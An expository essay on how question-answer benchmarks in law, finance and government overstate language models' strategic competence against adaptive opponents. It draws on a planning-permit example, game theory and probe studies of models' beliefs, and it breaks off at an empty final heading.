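# Knowing How Institutions Work and Acting Strategically Within Them: The Gap in Language Models and How to Measure It

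## Two abilities: stating how an institution works and getting something done in it

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now use them to answer questions, write documents and carry out tasks, some of which involve institutions. An institution, such as a court, a market, a parliament or a benefits agency, is a set of rules, offices and customs that determine who may do what. Researchers often measure what a model knows about law, politics, finance or public administration with a question-answer benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and report the share the model got right. A high share shows that the model can state how an institution works. It doesn't show whether the model could get something done inside the institution over weeks, against people who want it to fail. Whether it could varies from field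 to field.

Suppose a company wants to open a waste-sorting depot on the edge of a town, and the firm that runs the only existing depot wants the town to refuse the permit. The town's planning rules are ordinary. The planning office will not open a file without a noise survey and a traffic study. Anyone may object within 28 days of publication. The applicant may answer objections in writing until a week before the hearing, and after that the chair of the planning committee decides whether to admit anything new. The committee has nine members, and a decision needs five votes. The losing side has six weeks to appeal, on the ground that the committee overlooked relevant evidence. These rules fit on one page, and a written exam could test whether someone knows them.

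The company then has to act. It commissions the two studies, but its budget covers only one thorough study and one ordinary one, so it must choose which will be thorough. After it files, the rival objects on day 20 with noise measurements its engineers had taken at night. The company can answer at once, which leaves the rival eight days to attack the answer, or wait until the objection period closes and accept that some committee members will make up their minds in the meantime. It waits. The rival expected this and has spent the week with a residents' group, which on day 27 asks for a traffic inquiry that would delay the vote until after the local elections. The company now considers promising to keep its lorries off the road before eight in the morning. The promise might persuade the residents, but the company could not withdraw it, and the rival would tell the committee that it proves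 there is a traffic problem. At the hearing, the company needs five votes and a written record that will survive an appeal, and a remark that persuades a wavering member may be one that the rival quotes in the appeal.

Every fact on the page stayed true throughout, but the page alone wasn't enough to decide whether to reply on day 21 or day 29. That depends on what the rival will do next, which depends on what the rival expects the company to do.

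The page contains declarative knowledge, which is knowledge that can be stated. Procedural competence is the ability to carry an activity through, and it is shown by results, such as a complete file reaching the right office on time. Much of the company's work requires only procedural competence, since the clerk who checks the forms doesn't want the company to fail. Strategic competence is procedural competence where the outcome depends on other agents who pursue their own aims and respond to one's moves. (It is narrower than the "strategic awareness" discussed in some arguments about AI risk.) The rival in the story is an adaptive opponent because it observes what the company does and changes tactics in response.

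### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle (1945) drew a philosophical version of this distinction in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it, or he may think of it but not see that it fits the position or how to act on it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one too, and so on without end. Ryle concluded from this regress that knowing any number of truths does not amount to knowing how to do something.

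Ryle also argued that even factual knowledge has a practical side. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a list but, when told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, be unable to work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession". An exam question that requires candidates to use a fact therefore tests more than a question that only asks them to recite it.

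Ryle's view was the standard one among philosophers for a long time. Stanley and Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) rejected it and argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way you could swim. The regress stops because people can act on what they know without first contemplating it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing will open the door, but doesn't have to think that sentence before doing it.

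This view faces an obvious difficulty. A pupil at the poolside watches a swimmer, and the instructor tells him truly, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil now knows this fact but still can't swim. Defenders of the view usually answer that he knows it only by observation and needs to grasp it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this obscure, or suspect that it brings back Ryle's know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea more definite by comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into the smallest operations the system can already execute.

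The dispute makes little difference to how a test should be designed. Both sides have to accept that the pupil can repeat a true sentence about swimming and still be unable to swim. They disagree about whether he lacks knowledge of another fact, but either way the instructor finds out whether he can swim by having him try.

### How practice turns facts into procedures

Psychologists took up the same distinction as a question about learning. Anderson (1982), in *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill*, proposed that a learner begins with facts about the skill and uses general-purpose mental procedures to look them up one at a time, which is slow and takes up working memory. With practice the learner builds rules of the form "if the goal is this, then do that", which apply directly. Anderson called this conversion knowledge compilation and illustrated it with dialling a telephone number. At first one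 rule produces the first digit and another produces each later digit, and both need the number held in memory. With practice, consecutive rules merge and the digits become part of them, until a single rule remains: if the goal is to dial Mary's number, dial 432-2815. Anderson saw something similar in a geometry student who at first reread a theorem about congruent triangles phrase by phrase to use it, but after four more problems recognised almost at once where it applied.

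The gain in speed has a price, since the old rules could dial anyone and the new one can dial only Mary.

*Production Compilation* (Taatgen and Lee, 2003) reports that Anderson later gave up this mechanism because it had little empirical support and simulated learners picked up too many faulty rules, some of which sent the program into endless loops. ACT-R, the current theory in the same line, uses a more restricted successor called production compilation, which merges two rules only if the result needs no more than one look-up in memory. Learners can still draw too narrow a lesson. In Taatgen and Lee's simulated air traffic control task, a learner who once landed a DC-10 successfully on the short runway can form the rule "land a DC-10 on the short runway", even though this is allowed only in some weather. The depot company runs the same risk if it wins once by holding back its reply and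 makes a habit of it, but a rival, unlike the weather, may change because it has noticed the habit.

Practice also has to determine which knowledge comes to mind. Anderson (1996), in *ACT*, held that competence is built from many small units of knowledge, and that a person must also deploy the right ones at the right time. In ACT-R, which units a person deploys depends on how useful they have been in the past and how well they fit the present context. This gives a mechanism for Ryle's example of the player who knows the maxim but does not think of it.

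### Why the distinction fits language models awkwardly

Human learners usually get the rules from a book and the skill from doing. A language model's training text contains the rules of planning law, along with a great many descriptions of practice by people who had the skill, such as hearing transcripts, negotiators' memoirs, annotated chess games and advice columns on dealing with difficult neighbours. Ryle thought that practice comes before such descriptions: "Rules, like birds, must live before they can be stuffed." He had no reason to consider how much skill a learner could get from the descriptions alone. ACT-R, a theory of cognition, gives written examples a larger role in learning. In its 1993 version, as Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe it, a learner starts by adapting a worked example to the problem at hand, and general rules develop with repeated practice. A model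 has read more worked examples than any person could, but reading an example is different from using it on a problem of one's own.

Developers also train many models by reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. This is much closer to practice in Anderson's sense, so these models have done more than read about things. A model may have practised some activities at great length and others never. Outsiders often do not know which tasks a developer used, or whether any of them involved an opponent.

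The line between the two abilities is hard to draw. ACT-R keeps facts and procedures in separate stores, partly on the model of human memory. The classic evidence for that separation in humans is the patient H.M., who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery but improved over ten trials at tracing a star he saw only in a mirror. Even he needed fresh verbal instructions before each session, which complicates the evidence. In a language model, one set of numerical weights produces both the answer to an exam question and the next move in a negotiation, and both are text, so contrasting words with deeds does little to distinguish the abilities. Ryle himself counted persuading juries among the things people know how to do, and that is done almost entirely in words. The two abilities differ in the role the words play. "The applicant should ask for an extension" is a statement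 about the procedure, while a request for an extension that reaches the chair on day 27 is a step taken within it.

Some philosophers would object to the word "know" here. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) works out what the standard definitions of knowledge in epistemology would mean for a language model, and finds inconsistencies. For measurement, it is enough to say that a model knows a rule if it states the rule correctly and still does so when the question is reworded.

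Even so, the distinction has some empirical support. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* describes models that correctly inferred what other agents believed or wanted, then chose actions that did not fit those inferences. In the depot case, such a model would write in its notes that the rival is waiting for an early reply, and then reply early.

### What counts as evidence

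Correct statements are evidence of declarative knowledge, but showing procedural competence requires completing a whole task more than once, because a single success proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Katherine Hawley's example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe does not mind the smoke, but while smoking Susie taps on the cigarette packet without noticing, and the tapping drives him mad. She succeeds every time but does not know how to annoy him. Similarly, a company that gets its permit because a rival missed a deadline has not shown that it knows how to get one.

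Failure can also be misleading evidence of what a model knows how to do. A pianist who has lost her arms may still know how to play. Similarly, a language model may fail because of its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which it acts in a test. If the harness deletes a model's notes and the model loses track of the objection period, it has failed the task, but the failure may be weak evidence of what it could do with its notes intact.

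Showing strategic competence requires results against opponents who respond, preferably opponents of several kinds. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 groups of recent studies of chess play by people, engines and language models. They did not count strong moves alone as evidence that a player had looked ahead or planned. A strong move can come from a familiar pattern. A model that keeps winning with such moves still has strategic competence in that game by the definition above, but it is risky to assume that it will also win in a game with unfamiliar patterns.

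Results also depend on the opponent, since almost anyone looks skilful against a poor one. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, provides a measure that depends less on which opponent someone happens to face.

### A game with two players

One choice the company faces in the depot case is whether to pay for a thorough noise survey or a thorough traffic study. The rival can afford one serious attack, on noise or on traffic, and neither side learns the other's choice before the hearing. In this example, the company's chances of getting the permit are as follows.

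| | Rival attacks noise | Rival attacks traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays for noise survey | 80% | 50% |
| Company pays for traffic study | 20% | 80% |

A strategy is a full plan of play, which may include random choices. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. If the company always pays for the noise survey, the rival's best response is to attack traffic, which brings the company down to 50%. If the company always pays for the traffic study, the rival's best response is to attack noise, which brings it down to 20%. For any fixed pair of choices, one side would do better by switching.

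An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. In this game, both players must choose at random. If the company pays for the noise survey with probability *p*, its percentage chance of getting the permit is 80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) when the rival attacks noise and 50*p* + 80(1 − *p*) when the rival attacks traffic. The rival will choose the attack that gives the company the lower chance, so the company does best to make the two equal. This gives *p* = 2/3 and a 60% chance of the permit whatever the rival does. By the same reasoning, the rival should attack noise with probability 1/3.

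Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than against perfect play. Always paying for the noise survey has an exploitability of 10 percentage points (60 minus 50), always paying for the traffic study has 40, and the equilibrium strategy has zero. Choosing between the two by a fair coin toss also has an exploitability of 10, because the rival attacks noise and the company gets its permit half the time. Randomizing therefore removes exploitability only if the proportions are right.

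A model could get full marks in the exam by defining each of these terms and solving the equation. If it then paid for the noise survey in all twenty rounds of play because noise looks like the weak point, its exploitability would be 10 points.

Low exploitability, however, protects a player without helping it take advantage of a rival's mistakes. If the rival attacks noise every time out of habit, the equilibrium strategy still earns 60%, while a company that has spotted the habit and always pays for the noise survey earns 80%. Once the rival notices and switches to traffic, that company earns only 50%. Against an adaptive opponent, a player therefore has to judge how long a habit will last, which can't be worked out from the equation for *p*.

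The calculation is this simple because there are only two players and one's gain is the other's loss. If the residents' group joins with its own aims, or the two firms find a deal that suits them both, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees its player a fixed result, and other measures are needed alongside exploitability.

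## What question-answer tests measure and why their scores can overstate strategic ability

Most published scores for language models in law, finance and government come from question-answer benchmarks, where the model faces no opponent. A high score is weaker evidence of strategic competence when the examiner solved more of the problem while writing the question. This is easier to see in individual test items than in average scores.

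### Three test items

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 short legal tasks, many of which lawyers wrote by hand. In a task about lobbying, the model receives the title and summary of a bill before the US Congress, a company's name and the company's description of itself from its annual report. It must answer yes or no to whether the bill could be relevant to the company. One example pairs Alaska Air Group, which owns an airline, with a bill that would require federal employees to fly in coach class on most official trips. To reach the correct answer, yes, the model only has to recognize that federal employees buy airline tickets and that a rule about which tickets they may buy affects an airline's sales.

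In the test set for this task, the answer is no for 345 pairs of bill and company and yes for 145, so a model that always answered no would be right 70% of the time. Guha and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the yes items and the no items. The same model would score 50% on that measure.

Spotting relevant bills is ordinary legal work, and the airline's lobbyist has to do it too. The lobbyist must then decide whether to fight the bill, ask for an exemption, or keep quiet and let a competitor spend money fighting it. The right choice depends on what the bill's sponsors and the other airlines will do, but the test item covers only whether the bill is relevant.

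The finance item requires more of the model. *Finance Agent v2*, a benchmark from Vals AI, a company that tests language models, contains questions like those junior analysts answer from company filings. The model has six tools, including a search of those filings and a calculator. One question asks for the US health insurer Centene's medical loss ratio in 2020 and 2025, whether it had to pay policyholders a rebate in either year, and in which year it was closer to owing one. The ratio is the share of premiums an insurer spends on medical costs, and an insurer that falls below a legal minimum must return money to its customers. The question doesn't give the minimum or the figures, and Centene reports the ratio under a different name. In the answer Vals AI published, the model found ratios of 86.2% for 2020 and 91.9% for 2025, compared them with minimums of 80% and 85%, and correctly picked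 2020 as the closer year.

Vals AI divides each answer key into weighted checks, and a jury of three language models grades answers against them. An answer that fails a check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. The Centene answer scored 60 because it missed two checks that required it to state that the company owed no rebate in either year. The model had written that Centene owed none when treated as a single plan, but that the law applies to each state and plan separately, and that a Centene subsidiary had paid $87.5 million to policyholders in Missouri in 2025. If that is true, the answer lost marks for being more exact than the key. Vals AI wants every question to have a "single, unambiguous correct answer", but questions about real institutions do not always have one.

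*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on government affairs with questions generated from recent Chinese and English policy documents. One question asks what measures the law requires technology companies to take to popularise science, and it comes with the article that contains the answer. Under that article, companies *shall* run science activities for the public and are *encouraged* to open their laboratories and production lines to visitors. The model has to find these provisions and distinguish the requirement from the encouragement. Another language model then marks the answer against a reference, passing it if the main idea matches, the supporting details appear in the reference and nothing is made up.

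Yang and colleagues print several answers to this question to show how training on their benchmark improves a model. One answer they praise quotes only what companies are encouraged to do, although the question was about what the law requires. A company that wanted to keep its laboratory closed would base its case on that difference, and an official who missed it would lose the dispute.

### Which tests are near their ceiling

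When Guha and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, it averaged 89.9% on tasks that ask for the legal outcome of a set of facts and 59.2% on tasks that ask for a rule from memory. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard, which uses the same collection of tasks, with 88.56%, and the top twenty models were within three points of each other. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 86.02%, so newer models had added about two and a half points in fourteen months.

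The highest achievable score on LegalBench may be below 100%, because some of the answers are debatable. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, describe notice requirements. The accepted answer is Rule 4, which covers notice that a lawsuit has begun. Vals AI calls the question tricky because Rule 5 also deals with notice. A model that led with Rule 5 and mentioned Rule 4 later was marked wrong.

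Language models also now score highly on finance exams. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on mock papers for the three levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exam, a qualification for investment professionals. The model behind the original ChatGPT failed every level. On the multiple-choice papers, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% at Level I and GPT-5 scored 94.3% at Level II. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written answers at Level III, which were marked by a language model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a general pattern in which models reach the ceiling within months on tests designed to stay hard for years.

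The bar exam, which US lawyers must pass to practise, was an early example of why such results need careful reading. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), pointed out that this ranking relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking an exam they failed in July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates overall and the 42nd on the essays. Guha and colleagues objected instead that professional exams do not always resemble the work people would give a model.

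Scores are much lower on tests that involve research. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash led Finance Agent v2 in June 2026 with 57.86%. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* tests research on US law, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it on 5 November 2026 with 55.77%. Gemini 4 Carbon took an average of 52 minutes per question, whereas Claude Fable 5 spends about nine seconds on a LegalBench question.

| Test | What the model does | Best score | Date |
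|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I (mock) | Answers separate multiple-choice questions | 97.6% | 2025 |
| CFA Level II (mock) | Answers multiple-choice questions about short cases | 94.3% | 2025 |
| LegalBench | Mostly classifies short legal texts | 88.6% | October 2026 |
| POLIS-Bench | Answers questions about a policy text | 77% | 2025 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Researches company filings with tools | 57.9% | June 2026 |
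| Legal Research Bench | Researches US law with tools | 55.8% | November 2026 |

The difference between the third and last rows of the table does not measure the gap between knowing law and using it. Legal Research Bench gives credit only to answers that pass every check. On Finance Agent v2, where Vals AI reports results under both scoring systems, that rule alone lowers the models' scores by 11 to 13 points compared with partial credit. The POLIS-Bench figure is for DeepSeek-R1, the best of a group of models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better. No row of the table involves an opponent; the research tests are harder because the model has to find information, but nobody is trying to hide it.

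### The examiner has already chosen the facts

One of LegalBench's "issue-spotting" tasks uses posts from a public legal forum. In one post, a person on social support writes that the authorities want their bank information for the past twelve months and asks why. The model has to decide whether the post concerns public benefits. A lawyer reading the same post would have to think of benefits law unaided, whereas the model only has to confirm or reject a suggestion. Other tasks give the model more help by including the rule. In one, the prompt says that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods while the common law governs contracts for services and land, and the model has to decide which of them covers Alice's sale of a bicycle to Bob for $50.

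These are reasonable ways to test whether a model can apply a rule, but they don't test whether it will think of the rule when it needs to. Ryle's chess player failed in this way, since he knew the maxim but didn't think of it when he needed it. In the depot case, an exam could ask on what ground the losing side may appeal, and most candidates who had read the page would answer correctly. At the hearing, nobody asks about this, so the company's representative has to keep the appeal in mind while answering a friendly question about lorries, and realize unprompted that the answer will go into the record.

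### The model may have met the answer before

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. Guha and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that some of their tasks might have leaked into the training of the commercial models, whose developers do not disclose what they train on. They had taken many tasks from datasets that were already public, and they then published the whole collection. Patel and colleagues chose practice papers from 2024 and 2025 partly to reduce this risk, but a paper from 2024 can still reach the training data of a model released in November 2025. Vals AI keeps the 450 questions behind its Finance Agent v2 scores private, which is a stronger protection. (Testers can also write statutes of their own, which no model can have read.)

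POLIS-Bench shows how far familiarity with a test can raise a score. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 2,500 of their 3,058 questions and tested it on the other 558. Its accuracy rose from about 53% to about 96%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 37% both before and after training. The POLIS-Bench questions came from about 1,000 texts, or about three per text. If Yang and colleagues split them by question rather than by text, as their description suggests, then about 97% of the test questions shared a source text with at least one training question.

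This result is useful to an agency that wants a model to answer questions about those same policies, but it is weak evidence about anything else. The model may have become a better reader of policy, or it may have learned what the reference answers look like, and a score of 96% is consistent with either. The difference matters more when the model faces an opponent, because a memorised answer helps in the situation it was written for, and an opponent who knows the standard answer has a reason to create a different situation.

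### When each step depends on the one before

LegalBench tests one kind of legal reasoning at a time. Guha and colleagues contrast this with a law exam, in which a student must identify the issue, state the rule, apply it and draw a conclusion, all from the same facts, so an early mistake spoils the rest. Institutional plans are even longer. The depot company's plan runs from commissioning the studies to surviving an appeal, and most stages involve several steps.

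Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the model notices and repairs half of its errors, the failure rate at each step drops from 5% to 2.5%, and the plan's chance of success rises to 0.975²⁰, or about 60%. In general, a plan with *n* steps succeeds with probability [1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*)]ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate at each step and *r* is the share of errors repaired. This model would have to repair about 90% of its errors to complete the plan 90% of the time.

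The formula assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of success at one step does not depend on how the others went. This assumption often fails. A model that has misunderstood the planning rules will make several mistakes for the same reason, while one that has understood them will make hardly any. Errors are then concentrated in a few bad plans, and more plans have no errors than the formula predicts. Errors can also be concentrated at a single step that the model never gets right. The average success rate per step is 95% in every row below.

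| Where the errors fall | Share of 20-step plans that succeed |
|---|---|
| Independently, at any step | 36% |
| All in the same 5% of plans | 95% |
| All at one step, which fails every time | 0% |

A model that scores 95% on separate questions could have almost any success rate on the plan. The 36% figure is a reasonable first guess when we don't know how the errors are distributed, but people sometimes quote such figures too confidently.

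The formula also treats every error as equally easy to repair. An early mistake tends to cause later ones, which doesn't affect the 36%, because the plan has already failed by then, but does affect the 60%. If the company discovers at step 15 that it used the wrong traffic figures at step 5, it may have to redo ten steps, and the deadline for some of them will have passed. But many real plans can survive a failed step. An applicant who misses the first chance to answer an objection may get a second one at the hearing, so the first step did not have to succeed.

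Results on Finance Agent v2 are consistent with this but don't prove it. The best models score more than 70% on questions that mainly require finding and summarising figures, but no more than 23% on building financial models and comparing past acquisitions, where each number depends on earlier ones. Vals AI compared two models valuing the same company from its expected future cash flows. The larger model took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. The smaller one took 34 turns, and its final numbers were close but not accurate enough to earn credit. However, the harder categories also require more knowledge of industry conventions, so length alone may not explain the lower scores.

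### When someone is looking for the gap

An examiner chooses questions to cover a subject. An opponent chooses them to win, and this changes what an average is worth.

Suppose a contest has ten possible attacks, each with its own defence. A player who knows nine of the defences scores 90% on a test that asks about all ten. Against an opponent who picks attacks at random, the player also wins 90% of the time, so the test score accurately predicts the win rate. But an opponent who knows which defence is missing wins every time by choosing the matching attack. If a player with all ten defences would never lose, this player's exploitability, as defined in the previous section, is 100 percentage points.

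Most opponents do not know at the start which attack will work and have to search for it. Suppose that in a 20-round contest the opponent tries the ten attacks in random order, then repeats the first one that works. The search takes five or six rounds on average. If the player learns nothing during the contest, it wins about 4.5 rounds, although its test score would suggest 18, and a longer contest would not add any wins. A player that works out the tenth defence after its first defeat wins 19 rounds, which is better than its test score and only one fewer than if it had known that defence from the start. A fixed set of questions does not measure this ability to learn, only which defences the player already knows.

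Averages in real benchmarks hide gaps like this. In 2023, GPT-4 scored above 95% at recognising forum posts about immigration, traffic and inheritance law, but 70.6% at recognising posts about tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, some of the best models made almost no mistakes in quantitative methods, while strong models got roughly 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong. The pass rule they used for Level I requires at least 60% in every topic and 70% overall, which limits how weak a passing candidate can be in any one topic but can't reveal a single missing defence within it.

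How much this matters depends on how freely the opponent can choose what to contest. A litigant can't turn an inheritance dispute into a negligence dispute just because the other side is weak on negligence. But within the dispute, a good lawyer looks for the argument the other side is least prepared to answer, and may request documents or file a motion partly to find it.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, criticised question-answer tests for relying on fixed material with human answers, and had language models play one another instead. Twenty models played five board games on their platform, Qi Town, and every pair met once per game in each of three tournaments. The models received Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first and OpenAI's o4-mini came last, more than 160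 rating points behind, so Gemini would be expected to take about 72% of the points in their games. On Vals AI's LegalBench, the same two models scored less than a point apart, with o4-mini slightly ahead.

This result shows that two models can perform alike on questions and quite differently in play. It doesn't show that Gemini 2.0 Flash would be the better litigator, because board games are very different from law. Zhou and colleagues also found many cycles, in which one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Each pair played only one game per tournament, so luck could account for a good number of these. Where the cycles are real, no single score can rank the models, because which one is better depends on the opponent.

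### When a score is too low

Closed-book questions can also understate what a model can do. GPT-4's weakest category in LegalBench was recalling rules, at 59.2%, but a lawyer with the same weakness would look the rule up. Guha and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound because better instructions might improve the answers. Patel and colleagues found that GPT-4 failed the CFA Level II papers with 55.7% when told to answer directly, but passed with 69.9% when told to reason step by step first. Newer models gain little from this instruction on multiple-choice questions, since many of them already reason before answering. Gemini 3.0 Pro's score on written answers did rise, from 86.6% to 92.0%, but Patel and colleagues caution that part of the gain may come from a marker that favours longer answers.

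A model at work can also try again. If it solves a problem 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will be right 94% of the time. To benefit, the model must recognise the right attempt, the attempts must not share a misunderstanding, and the situation must allow all three. Retrying therefore helps a lot with preparation but much less with the moves themselves. The depot company can draft its reply to the objection as often as it likes and have someone look for weaknesses in each draft, but it can send the reply only once, and the rival reads what it sends.

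A closed-book score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on strategic competence. A model could do poorly on the test and still negotiate well when given the rules, just as some successful negotiators would fail a written test on contract law.

### Whether a test measures what it names

This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Bean and colleagues on what a valid benchmark needs: a precise definition of the ability, tasks that represent it, suitable scoring, and sound statistics with a check for contamination.

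POLIS-Bench judged each answer pass or fail and also measured how similar in meaning it was to the reference answer. Similarity turned out to be unsuitable as a score on its own. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had the highest similarity of the eleven general models but the lowest accuracy, 40%. Yang and colleagues explain that a model can get a high similarity score by repeating clauses from the policy without answering the question. They used the pass-or-fail judgement to catch this.

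LegalBench defines what it measures more clearly. Guha and colleagues sort its tasks into six kinds of legal reasoning, limit them to questions with clear answers, and state that the benchmark can't assess matters on which "reasonable minds may differ". The overall score is still a poor measure of how good a lawyer the model would be, because about three quarters of the tasks require the model to interpret a text, most often a contract clause, and only five of the 162 require it to recall a rule. The benchmark also excludes the kind of disputed question that usually leads to a lawsuit.

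Rystrøm and colleagues examined more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for agents, meaning models that act through tools with little supervision. They asked whether each benchmark used realistic tasks from the public sector, linked them into a process in which later tasks depend on earlier ones, and reported both cost and fairness. No benchmark met every criterion, largely because only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness. Only eight combined a linked process with relevance to the public sector, and the real number may be lower than eight. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed poorly with the human readers about which benchmarks had a linked process. In a sample that both had labelled, the model identified such a process in 27% of papers, while the humans identified one in 9%.

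Their criteria would make a benchmark much more informative about administrative work, and requiring linked tasks addresses the compounding problem, but none of the criteria requires an opponent. A benchmark could meet them all with a planning office where every applicant fills in the forms honestly and no rival objects. A high score on that benchmark would be good evidence of procedural competence.

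## Where correct knowledge fails to become a good move, and what training or tools repair

A model that knows the rules can still lose to a rival because it misjudges what the rival is doing, or because it judges the rival correctly and then makes a move that doesn't fit. The depot game from the first section illustrates both errors. Suppose the rival attacked on noise in seven of its last ten disputes, and the company therefore puts the chance of a noise attack at 70%. Paying for the noise survey gives a 71% chance of the permit (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50), while paying for the traffic study gives 38% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80). The committee would see the same weak file whether the company misread the record and expected a traffic attack (an error between observation and belief) or wrote "70% noise" in its notes and then ordered the traffic study (an error between belief and action).

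A wrong belief can also be harmless. The noise survey is the better purchase whenever the chance of a noise attack is above one third, so a company that wrongly puts the chance at 40% still buys the right study. Someone who watches only the moves can't tell how accurate the beliefs behind them were.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) calls these two failures the observation-belief gap and the belief-action gap, and measures them separately by examining the models' internals.

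### Reading a belief from a model's activations

They used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, because anyone can download these models and inspect their internal numbers. The models played three kinds of game. In the simplest, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt lists the points for every combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from past rounds. In a small form of poker, three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds, and the highest card still in play wins. In The Chameleon, a party game, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who was bluffing.

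As a model reads a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Sobotka and colleagues saved the activations from a middle layer just before the model chose its move. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict a fact hidden from the model, such as how often the opponent plays A. They tested the probe on games they had not used to fit it. They did not change the model or give it the probe's output. For comparison, they also gave the model the same game and asked it to state the hidden fact in words.

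The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where an ordinary probe was impractical and the researchers used a cruder method.

The researchers tested whether the model does some of the inference or only stores the game record, leaving all the inference to the probe. They fitted the same kind of formula to the raw record of payoffs and past moves. This formula did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting. It did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probe did much better, so the model must have worked something out. Comparing the probe with the model's stated answers is less fair, because the probe had learned from thousands of games with the correct answers attached and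 the model had to answer without that practice. Part of the difference between them may come from the probe having learned how to scale its estimates.

In this work, "belief" means the best estimate that a linear formula can extract just before the model moves, whether or not the model uses that estimate.

### How beliefs get worse as the game goes on

The beliefs were accurate when the inference was short. In one version of the A-or-B game, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, one who plays A 28% of the time and one who plays it 63%, and the probe had to identify which type the model was facing. Accuracy was above 75% for the larger models, but it fell below 65% when each type had different habits in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the types differed only in their payoffs, so that the model had to work out how each would play, accuracy stayed about the same or fell further,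 sometimes almost to chance. The models could estimate an opponent's habits and could estimate an equilibrium, but had trouble combining the two.

Llama and Qwen3, however, chose the best response more often in the version with different payoffs, where the opponent's type was hardest to read from the activations, than in the easiest version. With different payoffs, Llama chose it 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that these models chose an action directly from the past moves and the payoff table, without settling what type of opponent they faced. They also suggest that the lists of candidate strategies in the other prompts may have been a distraction. A company that has seen seven noise attacks in ten disputes can choose its study without working out what kind of firm its rival is.

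Beliefs also have to change with the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If the two types above are equally likely at the start and the opponent plays A, the probability of the first type should fall from 50% to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.63), or 31%. If the opponent plays B, it should rise to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.37), or 66%. In general, the logarithm of the odds between two types should shift by

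log [P(move | first type) / P(move | second type)].

For each round, the researchers computed the correlation between the actual shift and the one Bayes' rule prescribes, across hundreds of games. In early rounds the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule fairly well, and better than the stated beliefs did. The correlation had dropped to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the A-or-B game and by turn 3 of the other two games.

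The shifts also became too small. If the log-odds move only half as far as they should, one play of A lowers the probability of the first type from 50% to 40% instead of 31%. Such a model keeps updating in the right direction but reacts late when a rival changes its habits. Ten rounds fill only a few lines of text, so the model's context limit can't explain the decay.

Llama's activations also recorded past moves unevenly. In round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover and the middle ones the hardest. Sobotka and colleagues infer that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at first, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end. This is plausible but untested, because the opponents in those games played a fixed strategy and could not try it.

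### What the 95% figure means

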